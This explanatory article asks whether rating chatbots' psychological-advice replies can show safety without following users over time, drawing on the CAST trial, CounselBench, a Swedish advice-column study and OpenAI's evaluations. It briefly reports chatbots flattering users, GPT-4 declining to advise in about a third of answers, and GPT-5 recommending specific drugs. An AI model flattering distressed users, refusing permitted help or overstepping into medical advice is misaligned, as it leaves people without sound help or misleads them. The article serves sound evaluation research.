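# Whether chatbot replies can be judged safe for psychological advice without tracking users over time

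## Two ways to judge a chatbot's psychological advice

Chatbots built on large language models, such as ChatGPT, have become an ordinary source of psychological advice. People ask them how to get through a panic attack, whether a marriage is worth saving, or what to do about a persistent low mood. To assess whether this advice is safe, researchers can grade the chatbot's replies or track changes in how its users are doing. Grading takes hours or days, while tracking users takes weeks or months, and most tests so far have relied on grading. The dispute is over whether good grades are enough to call the advice safe.

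The answer affects many people. KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 American adults in February and March and found that 16% had used AI for mental health information or advice in the past year, as had 28% of those aged 18 to 29. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) put the figure at 19.2% for 12- to 21-year-olds in November 2025, up from 13.1% a year earlier and about the same as the share who had received professional counselling. Estimates vary with the wording of the question. When the Pew Research Center asked about "emotional support" in February 2026, 10% of adults said they used chatbots for it, according to The Next Web (2026).

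### The reply and the person

A response rating is a judgement of the text of a chatbot's reply, made by a person or another language model without information about what happened to the user. An outcome is a measured change in a person after using the chatbot, such as a change in symptoms or loneliness, or a crisis. A competent rater will notice many problems in a reply, such as advice to stop a medicine abruptly or a failure to address a clear hint of suicide. But at least four facts relevant to safety are not in the text.

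A grader who reads a single reply cannot see the user's engagement, meaning how much, how often and for how long they use the chatbot. Of the young people in RAND's survey who had sought mental health advice from a chatbot, nearly 43% did so at least monthly. The grader also cannot see emotional dependence, a reliance on the chatbot that causes distress when it is absent or that displaces other people. Shannon Wiltsey Stirman, a Stanford psychologist interviewed in *How Does That Large Language Model Make You Feel?* (Spichak, 2026), warned that a chatbot's safeguards "degrade over time", so after months of use it may respond to a disclosure quite differently than it does in a simulation.

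Graders also cannot tell whether anyone acts on the advice. In KFF's poll, 7% of all adults had used AI to help decide whether to seek professional mental health care. A reply that urges such a person to see a doctor gets full marks whether or not they book an appointment. Similarly, a foolish suggestion does little damage to someone who ignores it.

Judging a chatbot's advice also requires knowing what the person would have done without it. Among the 234 respondents to a KFF poll who had used AI for their mental health, 42% later saw a mental health professional, with a margin of error of 8 points. That figure would be alarming if the rest had been about to call a therapist and the chatbot put them off, but close to good news if they had nowhere else to turn. Some probably had nowhere else, since 19% of people who had used AI for any health question, physical or mental, gave the cost of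 seeing a provider as a major reason. Neither the poll nor a transcript can show how many people were in each situation.

Finally, a reply does not show who is reading it. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected answers from three leading chatbots to questions about health and money. A model judge, a language model that grades another model's output, scored the same answers for safety on a seven-point scale, once for a generic user and once with a particular user's profile. For highly vulnerable users, the score fell from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). In a second experiment, the researchers added details about the user to the question so that the chatbot could adapt its answer, but the gap did not fully close.

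The size of that drop is uncertain because the team did not validate the judge against human experts at scale, and the questions were not psychological. No real users took part, so the lower score is itself a response rating and not evidence of harm. But the problem it suggests is likely to be common in this field. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reported that almost half of the adults in severe psychological distress who use generative AI turn to it for this kind of help.

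Opinions about chatbots don't show whether their psychological advice is safe, because a person can be satisfied with advice and still get worse. Among KFF's mental health users, 85% were at least somewhat satisfied with the quality of the responses, and 92% of RAND's young users called the advice somewhat or very helpful. RAND's researchers cautioned that their figure may reflect the chatbots' tendency to flatter. The wider public is more negative. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*, found that 36% of US adults think chatbots do more to hurt than to help people who use them for depression, while 17% think the reverse and a third are unsure.

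### Measuring a change in a person

To detect whether someone has got worse, researchers score the person's symptoms at the start of a study and again at follow-up, days or months later. For depression they often use the PHQ-9, a questionnaire that asks how often in the past two weeks a person has had each of nine problems, such as poor sleep or little pleasure in doing things. The answers add up to a score between 0 and 27. The GAD-7 does the same for anxiety with seven questions, and each scale has a two-question version, the PHQ-2 and GAD-2. Some participants leave before follow-up, which researchers call attrition. If the people who feel worst leave first, the results make the chatbot look better than it is.

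A person's score can change even when their condition hasn't, because they will describe the same two weeks slightly differently on different days. Researchers use the scale's known reliability to calculate how much a score can change through measurement error alone, and they call a worsening "reliable deterioration" only if it exceeds that amount.

Even a reliable change in users can't be attributed to the chatbot without a comparison. People tend to look for advice when they feel at their lowest, and a month later many would feel better, and some worse, whatever they did. A control condition, which is whatever the comparison group gets, shows how much of the change would have happened anyway. Using a waiting list as the control compares the chatbot with no help at all, while using a chat about hobbies separates the effect of the advice from the effect of having something to talk to. In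 a randomised trial, chance decides who gets which condition, so a later difference between the groups suggests an effect of the condition rather than a difference in the kind of people who chose it.

### Surrogate endpoints and the CAST trial

Tracking outcomes over time is slow and expensive, and medical researchers have long looked for alternatives. One is a surrogate endpoint, a quick, cheap measure used in place of the outcome that matters, such as tumour shrinkage in place of survival. *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?*, by DeMets, Psaty and Fleming, explains that surrogate endpoints are appealing because they make trials shorter and smaller. Rating chatbot replies is appealing for the same reason.

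The classic case of a surrogate that misled doctors comes from cardiology. Irregular beats of the heart's lower chambers are associated with an almost fourfold increase in the risk of cardiac death. In the 1980s doctors had new drugs that suppressed those beats effectively, so the drugs seemed likely to save the lives of people who had survived a heart attack. Fleming and DeMets report in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* that more than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took them, though no trial had tested whether suppressing the irregular beats reduced deaths.

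The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) did check. Its investigators first gave each patient a drug and used a portable monitor to see whether the irregular beats subsided. They did in 1,727 of the first 2,309 patients, and the investigators randomly assigned only those patients to continue treatment or take a placebo. Every patient in the comparison had therefore already responded well on the surrogate measure. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) records that after an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo. The investigators stopped that part of the trial. The final count, summarised in Journal Watch, was 63 deaths among 755 patients on the two drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

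The irregular beats were a real warning sign, but a drug that removed the sign did not remove the danger. "A correlate does not a surrogate make," as Fleming and DeMets put it. The exact condition that a surrogate has to meet comes from the biostatistician Ross Prentice. Let λ be the rate at which the true outcome occurs at time t, let S be the record of the surrogate up to that time, and let x be the treatment. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, requires that

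λ(t | S, x) = λ(t | S)

The equation requires that once we know how the surrogate has behaved in a patient, knowing which treatment the patient received adds nothing to our knowledge of their risk. The surrogate must also predict the outcome, so λ(t | S) has to differ from λ(t). The drugs in CAST reduced irregular beats, the surrogate S, but raised the death rate. This could not have happened if the equation held and fewer irregular beats meant a lower risk.

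Whether the condition holds depends on which treatments are being compared. Prentice noted that blood pressure may stand in for heart disease when researchers compare blood pressure drugs, but is unlikely to when they compare drugs that lower cholesterol. DeMets and colleagues add that researchers have to establish the link by pooling completed trials that measured both the surrogate and the outcome. A link found for one drug may not hold for another in the same class.

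For chatbots, this condition means that response ratings can stand in for outcomes if users who received equally good replies deteriorate at the same rate, whichever chatbot they used. The condition fails if a chatbot also affects users in ways unrelated to the quality of its replies, perhaps because they lose sleep or spend evenings with it instead of with friends. The comparison with CAST is, if anything, generous to response ratings, because the heart monitors at least recorded something happening in the patient. A grader examines the treatment itself, which is more like testing the purity of a pill.

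### An invented trial of two chatbots

In an invented example, graders find 98% of replies acceptable for each of two chatbots, A and B. Researchers randomly assign 3,000 people, 1,000 to each chatbot and 1,000 to a control group without one, and everyone fills in the PHQ-9 at the start and after eight weeks. Sixty of A's users reliably deteriorate, compared with 90 of B's users and 60 people in the control group.

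The response ratings cannot separate A from B, but the outcomes can. A's group had 60 cases, the same number as the control group, so those cases look like the ordinary course of distress over eight weeks rather than harm caused by A. A may still have helped some users and harmed as many others, since the totals show only the net effect. B's group had 30 more cases than the control group, or one extra case for every 33 users. Chance could account for part of that gap, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 7 extra cases to about 53. With only 100 people per group, the researchers would have expected 9 cases in B's group and 6 in the control group, a difference that chance often produces.

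B's users could do worse even if its replies are equally good. They might write three times as often and so receive three times as many bad replies, even with the rate fixed at 2%, although heavy use can be a sign of distress as well as a cause of it. They might put off calling a doctor. Or the bad replies might go mostly to the people most easily harmed by them, which a percentage of all replies would not show. The trial would show that B's users did worse, but not which of these explanations was correct.

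### The case for each side

Those who hold that good replies are enough can point out that people judge other written advice by its content. Editors do not usually run a trial before they print a leaflet on grief or a newspaper column on jealousy, and nobody tracks the readers of self-help books. Harmful content is also often easy to recognise. Nobody needs an eight-week follow-up to know that a chatbot should not help a suicidal person find a method. Graders can catch that reply before a user sees it, whereas a trial detects harm only after someone has suffered it.

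Speed is another reason to judge the replies themselves. Developers replace their models so often that a trial as long as CAST may report on one that is no longer in use. Some of the worst harms are also too rare for trials of ordinary size to detect. With 1,000 people per group and eight weeks of use, researchers would have almost no chance of detecting a doubled suicide rate.

In health care, "safe" describes effects on patients, and the opposing view starts from that meaning. Regulators broadly take the same line with products sold as treatment. On this view, the comparison with leaflets looks weak. Unlike a leaflet, which is finite and the same for every reader, a chatbot writes something new for each user, at any hour and for as long as the user wants. The evidence is also thin on this view. Wiltsey Stirman told Spichak that most of the studies in a review she co-wrote had few participants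 and did not use validated outcome measures.

Outcome evidence also has limits. A trial's result applies only to the kind of people who took part, and *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, argues that doctors have applied CAST's result too broadly, extending it from heart attack survivors to patients with quite different conditions. Some trials may also never happen. Nicholas Jacobson, a Dartmouth College researcher who developed a therapy chatbot, told Spichak that he will not test it against general-purpose models because he considers their use for this purpose potentially "profoundly unsafe", a judgement he has made without waiting for a trial's outcomes.

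Both sides can accept that a plainly dangerous reply is enough to call a chatbot unsafe. They disagree about whether a long run of acceptable replies shows that a chatbot is safe. If chatbots harm people mainly through the content of individual replies, careful grading will find most of the harm, and trials will add little except delay. If much of the harm comes from replies repeated over time, from people no longer seeking help elsewhere, or from the reader's circumstances, graders could approve every reply and still miss it.

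## Clinicians rate written advice blind: a Swedish newspaper column, 2025

Graders are most credible when they know the field and don't know who wrote what they are grading. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues (2025) had such graders rate advice from OpenAI's GPT-4 and from the psychologists, psychotherapists and psychiatrists who answer readers' letters in Dagens Nyheter, a major national newspaper in Sweden.

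The researchers collected 26 of the newspaper's advice columns from 2020 to 2024. They gave GPT-4 20 of them as reference material and told it to imitate a professional psychologist writing for a Swedish advice column. GPT-4 then answered the letters from the other six, and the researchers lightly edited its answers to remove giveaways such as bullet points. ChatGPT users ordinarily get unedited replies written without those expert columns, so the study's answers were probably closer to a columnist's than the replies users would see.

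Forty-three clinicians, nearly all psychologists, usually read two letters each, with both answers to each letter. They scored every answer from 1 to 5 on scientific quality and on three kinds of empathy: emotional (sharing the person's feelings), cognitive (understanding them) and motivational (wanting to respond to the person's needs). They also guessed whether an expert or an AI had written each answer, and chose the answer they preferred. The team had planned for 64 clinicians but ran short of money and time, and collected ratings of 208 answers.

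| Average score (1–5) | GPT-4 | Expert | Odds ratio, GPT-4 against expert (95% interval) | Believed to be AI | Believed to be expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific quality | 3.46 | 3.21 | 1.53 (0.92–2.53) | 2.93 | 3.75 |
| Emotional empathy | 3.45 | 3.05 | 1.79 (1.10–2.93) | 2.42 | 4.12 |
| Cognitive empathy | 3.67 | 3.39 | 1.55 (0.94–2.56) | 2.91 | 4.19 |
| Motivational empathy | 3.66 | 3.27 | 1.84 (1.12–3.04) | 2.83 | 4.13 |

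An odds ratio of 1.79 means that the odds of scoring above any given point on the scale were 1.79 times as high for GPT-4's answers as for the experts'. GPT-4 did significantly better on emotional and motivational empathy. For scientific quality and cognitive empathy, the interval includes 1 (no difference), but the study was too small to detect odds ratios below about 1.6. One columnist wrote four of the six expert answers, so the results might have been different with another columnist, who could have outscored GPT-4 or trailed it by more.

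### Real and believed authorship

The clinicians guessed the author correctly 45% of the time, which is not statistically different from chance. But their guesses were strongly associated with their scores. Answers they attributed to an expert averaged 4.12 on emotional empathy, compared with 2.42 for answers they attributed to an AI. That 1.7-point gap is more than four times the 0.4-point gap between GPT-4 and the actual experts. When clinicians chose between two answers, they about 94% of the time preferred the one they believed an expert had written.

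Franke Föyen and colleagues interpret this as a bias in favour of experts. They cite earlier studies in which people found advice less credible and less empathetic once they learned that it came from an AI, so belief about who wrote the advice probably has some effect. But nobody told the Swedish clinicians who wrote each answer. They guessed while reading, so their opinion of an answer may have shaped their guess. A clinician who found an answer cold, for example, may have concluded for that reason that a machine wrote it.

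This would explain why believed authorship made so much more difference than real authorship. Each real author wrote some answers that a given clinician liked and some that they didn't, so the averages are close. But when clinicians guessed the author, they would be sorting the answers by how much they liked them. This would also fit the 45%, since clinicians who credit the warmer answer to the human will often be wrong if GPT-4's is warmer. Chance could easily produce the same figure, though. To find out how much belief matters, researchers would have to attach author labels at random, including false ones.

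Either explanation is a problem for using ratings as a measure. If clinicians' beliefs about who wrote an answer drive the scores, the scores partly measure their attitudes to AI, and hiding the author's name doesn't help much because they guess anyway. If a general impression of the answer drives both the scores and the guesses, asking about several qualities adds little. The three empathy scores had an average correlation of 0.74 with one another, which suggests that many clinicians were rating how much they liked the answer overall. Blinded clinicians also differ from chatbot users, who normally know that a machine is answering them.

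The study did not observe anyone using the advice. The people who had written to the newspaper could read the expert's column, but none received GPT-4's answer, and the researchers didn't ask them what they did next or how they were a few months later. Nobody could reply to the expert or GPT-4, or come back with a second problem. The clinicians did not rate safety either, because the questionnaire had no item about possible harm from the advice.

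The paper's limitations section discusses the dominance of one columnist, the raters' unverified credentials and the convenience sample, but not the absence of the people receiving the advice. Elsewhere, the researchers call for work on "outcomes and engagement" when AI assists psychological support. Their results support the narrower claim that GPT-4, with good source material and light editing, could write newspaper advice that clinicians rated at least as highly as a columnist's.

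### CounselBench and the safety of the text

Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) used a similar design on a much larger scale in *CounselBench*, and did ask about safety. They took 100 questions from CounselChat, a public forum where verified therapists answer anonymous users, and had GPT-4, Meta's Llama 3.3 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answer each one. They used the forum answer with the most votes as the human answer. A hundred mental health professionals then rated the answers without knowing that any came from a machine. Five of them rated each answer, for a total of 2,000 evaluations.

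The therapists' answers scored worst on all six measures. They averaged 2.60 out of 5 for overall quality, compared with 4.29 for Llama 3.3 and just under 3.3 for both Gemini and GPT-4. The toxicity measure covered harmful, stigmatising or dismissive language, with 1 as the best score. The therapists averaged 2.56 on it, and the models between 1.36 and 1.78. The professionals also flagged "medical advice", meaning guidance that only a licensed professional should give, in 17% of their ratings of the therapists' answers, compared with 14% for Llama 3.3, 8% for Gemini and 7% for GPT-4.

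If these numbers are taken as a measure of safety, practising therapists rank below three chatbots that are now well out of date. This is partly because forum posts are informal, and a therapist dashing one off is not doing therapy. The study's definition of medical advice also fits poorly with blind grading. Therapists on CounselChat were allowed to recommend cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) or a mindfulness exercise, but chatbots were not, so whether a recommendation broke the rule depended on who wrote it, which the graders did not know.

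A simpler explanation for GPT-4's low rate of flags is that about a third of its answers declined to give advice and recommended a professional. Such an answer can hardly contain bad advice, but it may be useless to someone who has no professional to turn to. Tang (2026), in *Can ChatGPT Be Your Therapist?*, an account published by the researchers' university, calls GPT-4 the safest of the three models. Newer models still differ a good deal in how often they recommend a professional. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of the mental health interventions that language models recommend, found that 63.5% of replies from Claude Opus 4.5 advised consulting a professional, compared with 97.7% from Grok 4.3, so a grader who gives credit for that advice would favor Grok on this point.

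Expert ratings are more convincing when the graders look for one specific fault. In the second part of CounselBench, ten professionals wrote 120 realistic questions designed to provoke one of six faults, such as naming a particular drug or making assumptions about the person. Five other professionals checked the replies of nine models. GPT-5, the newest, recommended specific medication in 47% of its replies to the questions meant to elicit this, while GPT-4 never did. GPT-5 also suggested specific therapy techniques in 85% of the relevant replies, compared with 20% for GPT-4. But the graders found GPT-5 judgemental 5% of the time, compared with 25% for GPT-4.

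There were only 20 questions for each fault, so the 47% amounts to about nine replies. Still, the comparison shows that a model's good record doesn't carry over to its successor.

Rating these answers is hard to automate. Li and colleagues had nine language models grade the same forum answers as the professionals. All nine gave every source the best possible toxicity score, and most found none of the sentences that at least two professionals had marked as toxic or factually wrong. On the 120 provocative questions, the best model judge had an F1 score of 0.50. F1 combines the share of real faults that a judge finds with the share of its flags that are correct, and a perfect judge scores 1.

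### Different panels and different tasks

The professionals in CounselBench agreed with one another fairly well. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.72 for toxicity to 0.83 for empathy. But another panel using a different questionnaire might not reach the same verdict. In *Assessing the Quality of Mental Health Support in LLM Responses* (Badawi, Laskar and colleagues, 2026), two raters with psychiatric training scored 4,500 replies from nine models, including some replies to questions from the same forum. Safety averaged 4.89 out of 5, and every model scored above 4.5. Empathy was lower, at 4.03. Because every model got nearly full marks for safety, that scale is of little use for telling a safer model from a more dangerous one.

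The task matters as well, because a newspaper column calls for a long, confident answer to a stranger who can't be asked anything, and chatbots readily produce such answers. Scholich and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, tested something closer to a conversation. They wrote two scenarios of five or six messages each, one of which led to suicidal thoughts, and collected responses from 17 licensed therapists and several chatbots. On average, the therapists asked the person to elaborate 6.6 times and the chatbots 3.4 times. The chatbots made 7.4 suggestions, compared with 3.0 from the therapists, and used more than three times as many words.

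The therapists then read six of the chatbot logs without knowing which chatbot had written them. They found elements of good therapy, such as validation, but also too much advice and too few questions. The researchers concluded that general-purpose chatbots were unsuitable for mental health conversations, particularly in a crisis. Clinicians in the Swedish study had preferred a chatbot's writing, whereas the therapists here found serious fault with chatbots' conversation, although the models date from about the same period. The messages sent to the chatbots were scripted and stayed the same whatever the chatbots replied, so this study also could not show how a person would have reacted.

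CounselBench leaves no room for the user to react to the advice. Its prompt, which *CARE-MH* (2026) reproduces in a comparison of several such benchmarks, instructs the model to write one response, "assuming there will be no further interaction". This assumption is realistic for a forum, where most people get one answer and no follow-up, but not for someone who opens the same chatbot every evening.

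### Expert ratings and patients' outcomes

None of these studies can show whether people who receive highly rated advice do better, because none followed anyone who received it. Psychotherapy researchers have studied a similar question for decades by having experts score recordings of therapy sessions, then correlating those scores with patients' symptoms at the end of treatment. A correlation of 0 would mean that the scores don't help predict who improves, and 1 that they predict it perfectly.

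Webb, DeRubeis and Barber (2010), in *Therapist adherence/competence and treatment outcome*, reviewed studies of two such scores. Adherence is how closely the therapist follows the treatment's methods, and competence is how skilfully the therapist uses them. Adherence correlated with outcome at 0.02 and competence at 0.07, neither distinguishable from zero. One explanation they gave is that the two play little role in whether symptoms change, but they warned that results varied widely between studies.

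Later evidence is more favourable to competence. *Associations between treatment adherence-competence-integrity (ACI) and adult psychotherapy outcomes* (Power, Noble and colleagues, 2022) pooled 62 studies and found a correlation of 0.17 between therapists' competence and patients' outcomes, while adherence again showed no significant link. But some therapists get better results than others for reasons unrelated to technique, such as their manner with people. In the seven samples whose analysis allowed for differences between therapists, the correlation for competence was only 0.03. Those samples included just 517 patients, so the true correlation could be anywhere from −0.15 to 0.21, a range that includes 0.17.

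The link may be stronger when therapists follow a well-defined treatment. *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care* cites a meta-analysis of CBT alone that found a correlation of 0.38 between competence and outcome for depression. *CBT Competence in Novice Therapists Improves Anxiety Outcomes*, which followed patients for up to 18 months, also found that those with more competent therapists did better. The experts in these studies could compare a session with an agreed method. There is no such method for answering a newspaper letter about a marriage, and the Swedish clinicians scored "scientific quality" with a single question.

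Measures of the relationship between therapist and patient predict outcomes better overall. Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2018), in *Therapist empathy and client outcome*, found a correlation of 0.28 between therapist empathy and outcome across 82 samples and 6,138 clients. Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues (2018), in *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy*, found the same correlation in 295 studies of the alliance, the working partnership between therapist and patient. For internet therapy it was 0.275. These correlations are still modest. If alliance and outcome scores both follow a bell curve, the patient with the stronger alliance in a random pair will have the better outcome about 59% of the time. With a correlation of 0.07, it would be 52%.

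The correlations are probably higher partly because the scales also measure the patient's part in the treatment. An expert who scores competence judges the therapist's technique. The alliance depends on whether patient and therapist agree on goals and work together, and patients often rate it themselves, with items such as "My therapist and I respect each other". These ratings reflect how the treatment is going for that patient.

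Alliance ratings may also reflect factors unrelated to the therapist's skill. A patient who is already improving may think better of the therapist, and a hopeful patient may give more positive answers about both the alliance and their symptoms. This can't fully explain the link between alliance and outcome, because Flückiger and colleagues found that it held whether patients, therapists or observers did the rating. The low correlations for competence may also be partly an artefact, because clinical trials train and supervise therapists to a common standard, so their competence varies little.

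The 0.28 may not apply to the Swedish clinicians' empathy ratings. A later review, *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2023), examined remarks in which a therapist conveys an understanding of what the client has said. Across 43 samples, it found virtually no relation between the use of such remarks and how well the session or treatment went. The reviewers pulled this result somewhat towards zero by entering a correlation of 0 whenever a study reported only that its result was not significant. They also counted reflections without regard to how well the therapist made them, whereas the Swedish clinicians judged quality. But timing and adjustment to the client's response seem to matter a great deal, and a single written answer leaves no room for adjustment. Flückiger and colleagues make a similar point about the alliance: "one cannot code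 a particular response as representing the 'alliance'".

Ratings of chatbots may still be informative. Chatbots have not all passed the same training, so they may differ more than the therapists in a trial do. A rating that identifies a chatbot that recommends drugs to strangers could therefore predict outcomes better than a rating that separates two competent professionals. Graders can also average the scores of hundreds of replies from one model, which removes much of the noise in any single score. But to treat those averages as a surrogate endpoint, researchers would need outcome data for the users of several chatbots.

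Some researchers have begun to score chatbots with the kinds of scales used for therapists. *CARE-Bench* (2025) rates language models on the therapeutic relationship, empathic understanding and counselling skills over conversations of several turns. This improves on grading single answers because the counsellor can ask a question, or misjudge a mood and recover. The clients, however, are also language models, which play people in distress according to principles set by experts. A high score for the relationship therefore describes an exchange between two programs, with no patient whose symptoms could be measured a month later.

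## A developer grades its own model's replies: OpenAI's tests, 2025 and 2026

Outside researchers can grade a chatbot's replies, but unlike its developer, they can't change the model and seldom see its live conversations. On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published later that month, reported that the update had led to 65 to 80% fewer replies that fell short of the company's standard.

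### How OpenAI set and applied its standard

OpenAI worked on three areas: psychosis and mania, self-harm and suicide, and emotional dependence, which it calls "emotional reliance". It followed the same five steps in each. Staff mapped the possible kinds of harm, then looked for them in tests, real conversations and user research. Outside experts reviewed the definitions and policies. OpenAI then retrained the model and changed the product, for instance by adding reminders to take breaks during long sessions. Finally, it measured the replies again.

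OpenAI sets out the standard in detailed guides it calls taxonomies, which describe the features of a sensitive conversation and what good and bad replies look like. If a user seems delusional, the model should respond with empathy without affirming the delusion. It should direct a suicidal user to professional help such as a crisis line. If someone seems attached to ChatGPT at the expense of their relationships, well-being or obligations, the model should encourage contact with other people.

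Of the more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners who helped OpenAI, some wrote ideal replies, some analysed or rated the model's replies, and some gave general advice. The psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies from the new model and earlier models.

Dangerous conversations are rare, so a random sample of ordinary conversations would contain few of them. OpenAI instead built a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations for each area, choosing examples likely to draw a bad reply. A model graded the replies. The main measure in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) is "not_unsafe", the share of replies that contain nothing the company's policy prohibits. Between the August and October versions of the model, this score rose from 0.507 to 0.976 for emotional reliance. For "mental health", which here means delusions, psychosis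 and mania, it rose from 0.273 to 0.926.

| | Psychosis and mania | Self-harm and suicide | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate on hard test, August version | 27% | 77% | 50% |
| Pass rate on hard test, October version | 92% | 91% | 97% |
| Estimated fall in substandard replies in live traffic | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, clinicians' ratings | 39% | 52% | 42% |
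| Estimated share of weekly users showing signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Estimated share of messages showing signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |

### What the scores support

OpenAI cautions that the error rates on these tests do not represent ordinary traffic and that the tests may change. The August version scored badly partly because OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled poorly. A new model that failed just as often, but on different cases, would score higher on them.

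The estimates from live traffic, meaning real users' conversations, should be less affected by this problem, and they also point to a real but smaller improvement. On the hard test for psychosis and mania, failures fell by 90%, from 73% of replies to 7%. In live traffic the estimated fall was 65%, though this figure is still based on ratings of replies.

OpenAI used the taxonomies both to train the model and to grade it, so high scores show that the model learned the standard, but not that the standard is right. The clinicians' ratings are a partial check on the standard, and they suggest a more modest improvement. On emotional reliance, the clinicians found 42% fewer undesired replies from the new model than from GPT-4o. The model judge objected to only 2.4% of the new model's replies. If the clinicians had objected to the same share, they would have objected to only about 4% of GPT-4o's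 replies, which is hard to believe because the conversations were chosen for their difficulty. The clinicians were probably stricter than the model judge or rated harder conversations.

The clinicians agreed with one another on whether a reply was desirable 71 to 77% of the time, which OpenAI describes as fair reliability. The agreement expected by chance depends on how often they approved of replies, which OpenAI did not report. Two clinicians who each approved half the replies at random would agree 50% of the time. If each approved 80% at random, they would agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and 71% would be barely better than chance.

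OpenAI also describes the same scores differently in its two documents. In its public post, it calls 97% of replies on emotional reliance "compliant with our desired behavior", while in the addendum it describes the scores as measuring the absence of prohibited content. A reply can contain nothing prohibited and still be unhelpful, as many of GPT-4's refusals to advise were in CounselBench.

### How many users show each sign

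The small percentages in the table represent many people, because ChatGPT has more than a billion users a week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). If the 2025 estimates still hold, about 700,000 people a week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 1.5 million have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 1.5 million show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some people belong to more than one of these groups.

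OpenAI warns that these estimates may change materially, because small detection errors matter a lot when a sign is this rare. Suppose that 700 of every million users show signs of psychosis or mania, and that a detector finds all of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand other users. It would flag about 1,700 people, about 1,000 of them wrongly. A detector can also miss people, such as a user who depends on ChatGPT but never writes anything that reveals it.

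### A compliant reply and a less dependent user

OpenAI gives an example of a good reply on emotional reliance, in which ChatGPT answers a user who prefers talking to AIs over real people. ChatGPT thanks the user, says it is there to add to what people offer, not to replace them, and tells the user they deserve connection with others too. It also offers to be there "anytime you want to think out loud" and ends by asking what makes these conversations easier than talking to people.

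A grader can confirm that this reply encourages human contact. The user might then call a friend, or might answer the closing question and come back the next evening. A warm reply about the value of friendship could even make ChatGPT more enjoyable to talk to. The reply gets the same grade in every case, so an 80% fall in substandard replies does not show that anyone became less dependent.

OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show heightened attachment is more relevant than its grades of replies, because it counts people. But the company published only one estimate, so readers can't compare the share before and after the update. Even a fall in the share would be ambiguous, since attached users might have moved to another chatbot or learned to stop mentioning their attachment.

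To test whether its grades are related to dependence, OpenAI would have to follow the same people for weeks or months. It would need to record the quality of the replies they received, their hours of use, their distress when ChatGPT was unavailable and the time they spent with other people. Chat logs cover only the first two, so OpenAI would need questionnaires for the rest.

OpenAI would also have needed a comparison group. It could have given the October version to a random half of users a few weeks before everyone else and compared the two groups. This would have shown whether the update reduced dependence, although it's hard to defend leaving people on a version that the company believed was worse for them. Establishing reply grades as a surrogate endpoint would take such comparisons across several updates.

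OpenAI reported no user outcomes in its October post or in the addendum. *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published in February, announced new tests that simulate extended conversations and a planned feature to alert a trusted contact when an adult user may need support, but it also reported no user outcomes. OpenAI's four-week study with the MIT Media Lab measured dependence in real users, but it came before the October update and so can't show that update's effects. Independent research may provide more evidence. OpenAI offered up to $2 million for outside work on safety and well-being and received more than 1,000 applications, according to its *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025).

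### MentalHealthBench

The tests of October 2025 covered emergencies and heavy reliance on ChatGPT, but most people who ask it for psychological advice are in neither situation. In September 2026 OpenAI released MentalHealthBench, an open benchmark developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts. OpenAI wrote that earlier evaluations had concentrated on emergencies and used broad, predefined criteria. The new benchmark also covers everyday matters such as stress, difficult relationships and how to support someone else.

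The benchmark contains 1,215 synthetic conversations in 19 languages, according to DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026), an automatically generated brief on a Chinese technology news site. Clinicians from 22 countries wrote 5,262 weighted criteria for grading the replies, a little over four per conversation. The conversations simulate four kinds of user, including teenagers, adults and carers.

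Weights let clinicians decide which failures matter most. In an invented example, a mother writes that her teenage son has stopped leaving his room. A reply earns 5 points for asking whether he might harm himself, 3 for suggesting a realistic next step and 2 for not guessing at a diagnosis. A reply that fails only the first criterion gets 5 out of 10, while one that fails only the last gets 8. With equal weights, both would get two thirds of the points.

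Criteria like these can give credit for useful advice, which a check for prohibited content cannot do. But an average score may not show how a model fails. A model that scores 90% may have made small omissions in most conversations, or it may have handled nearly all of them perfectly and a few dangerously, which is much worse for safety.

A company that grades its own models might also use a judge that favours them. Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *HealthBench-Psych*, using the 610 mental health conversations among the 5,000 in HealthBench, an earlier OpenAI benchmark with criteria written by physicians. Judges from three vendors graded 20 models and ranked them almost identically, with a Kendall's tau of at least 0.92. At that level, any two judges would order at most about eight of the 190 possible pairs of models differently.

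So favouritism made little difference to the rankings on that benchmark. The judges could still all miss the same problem, as the model judges in CounselBench did with toxic language. Flathers and colleagues found the leading models statistically tied, so developers and users can't use the benchmark to identify the safest of them.

### What a clean record can rule out

Suppose that a model gets through all 1,215 MentalHealthBench conversations without one dangerous reply. Its true failure rate could still be above zero, because a rare failure may simply not have come up. If the true rate is p and the conversations are independent, the chance of n clean conversations in a row is

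(1 − p)ⁿ

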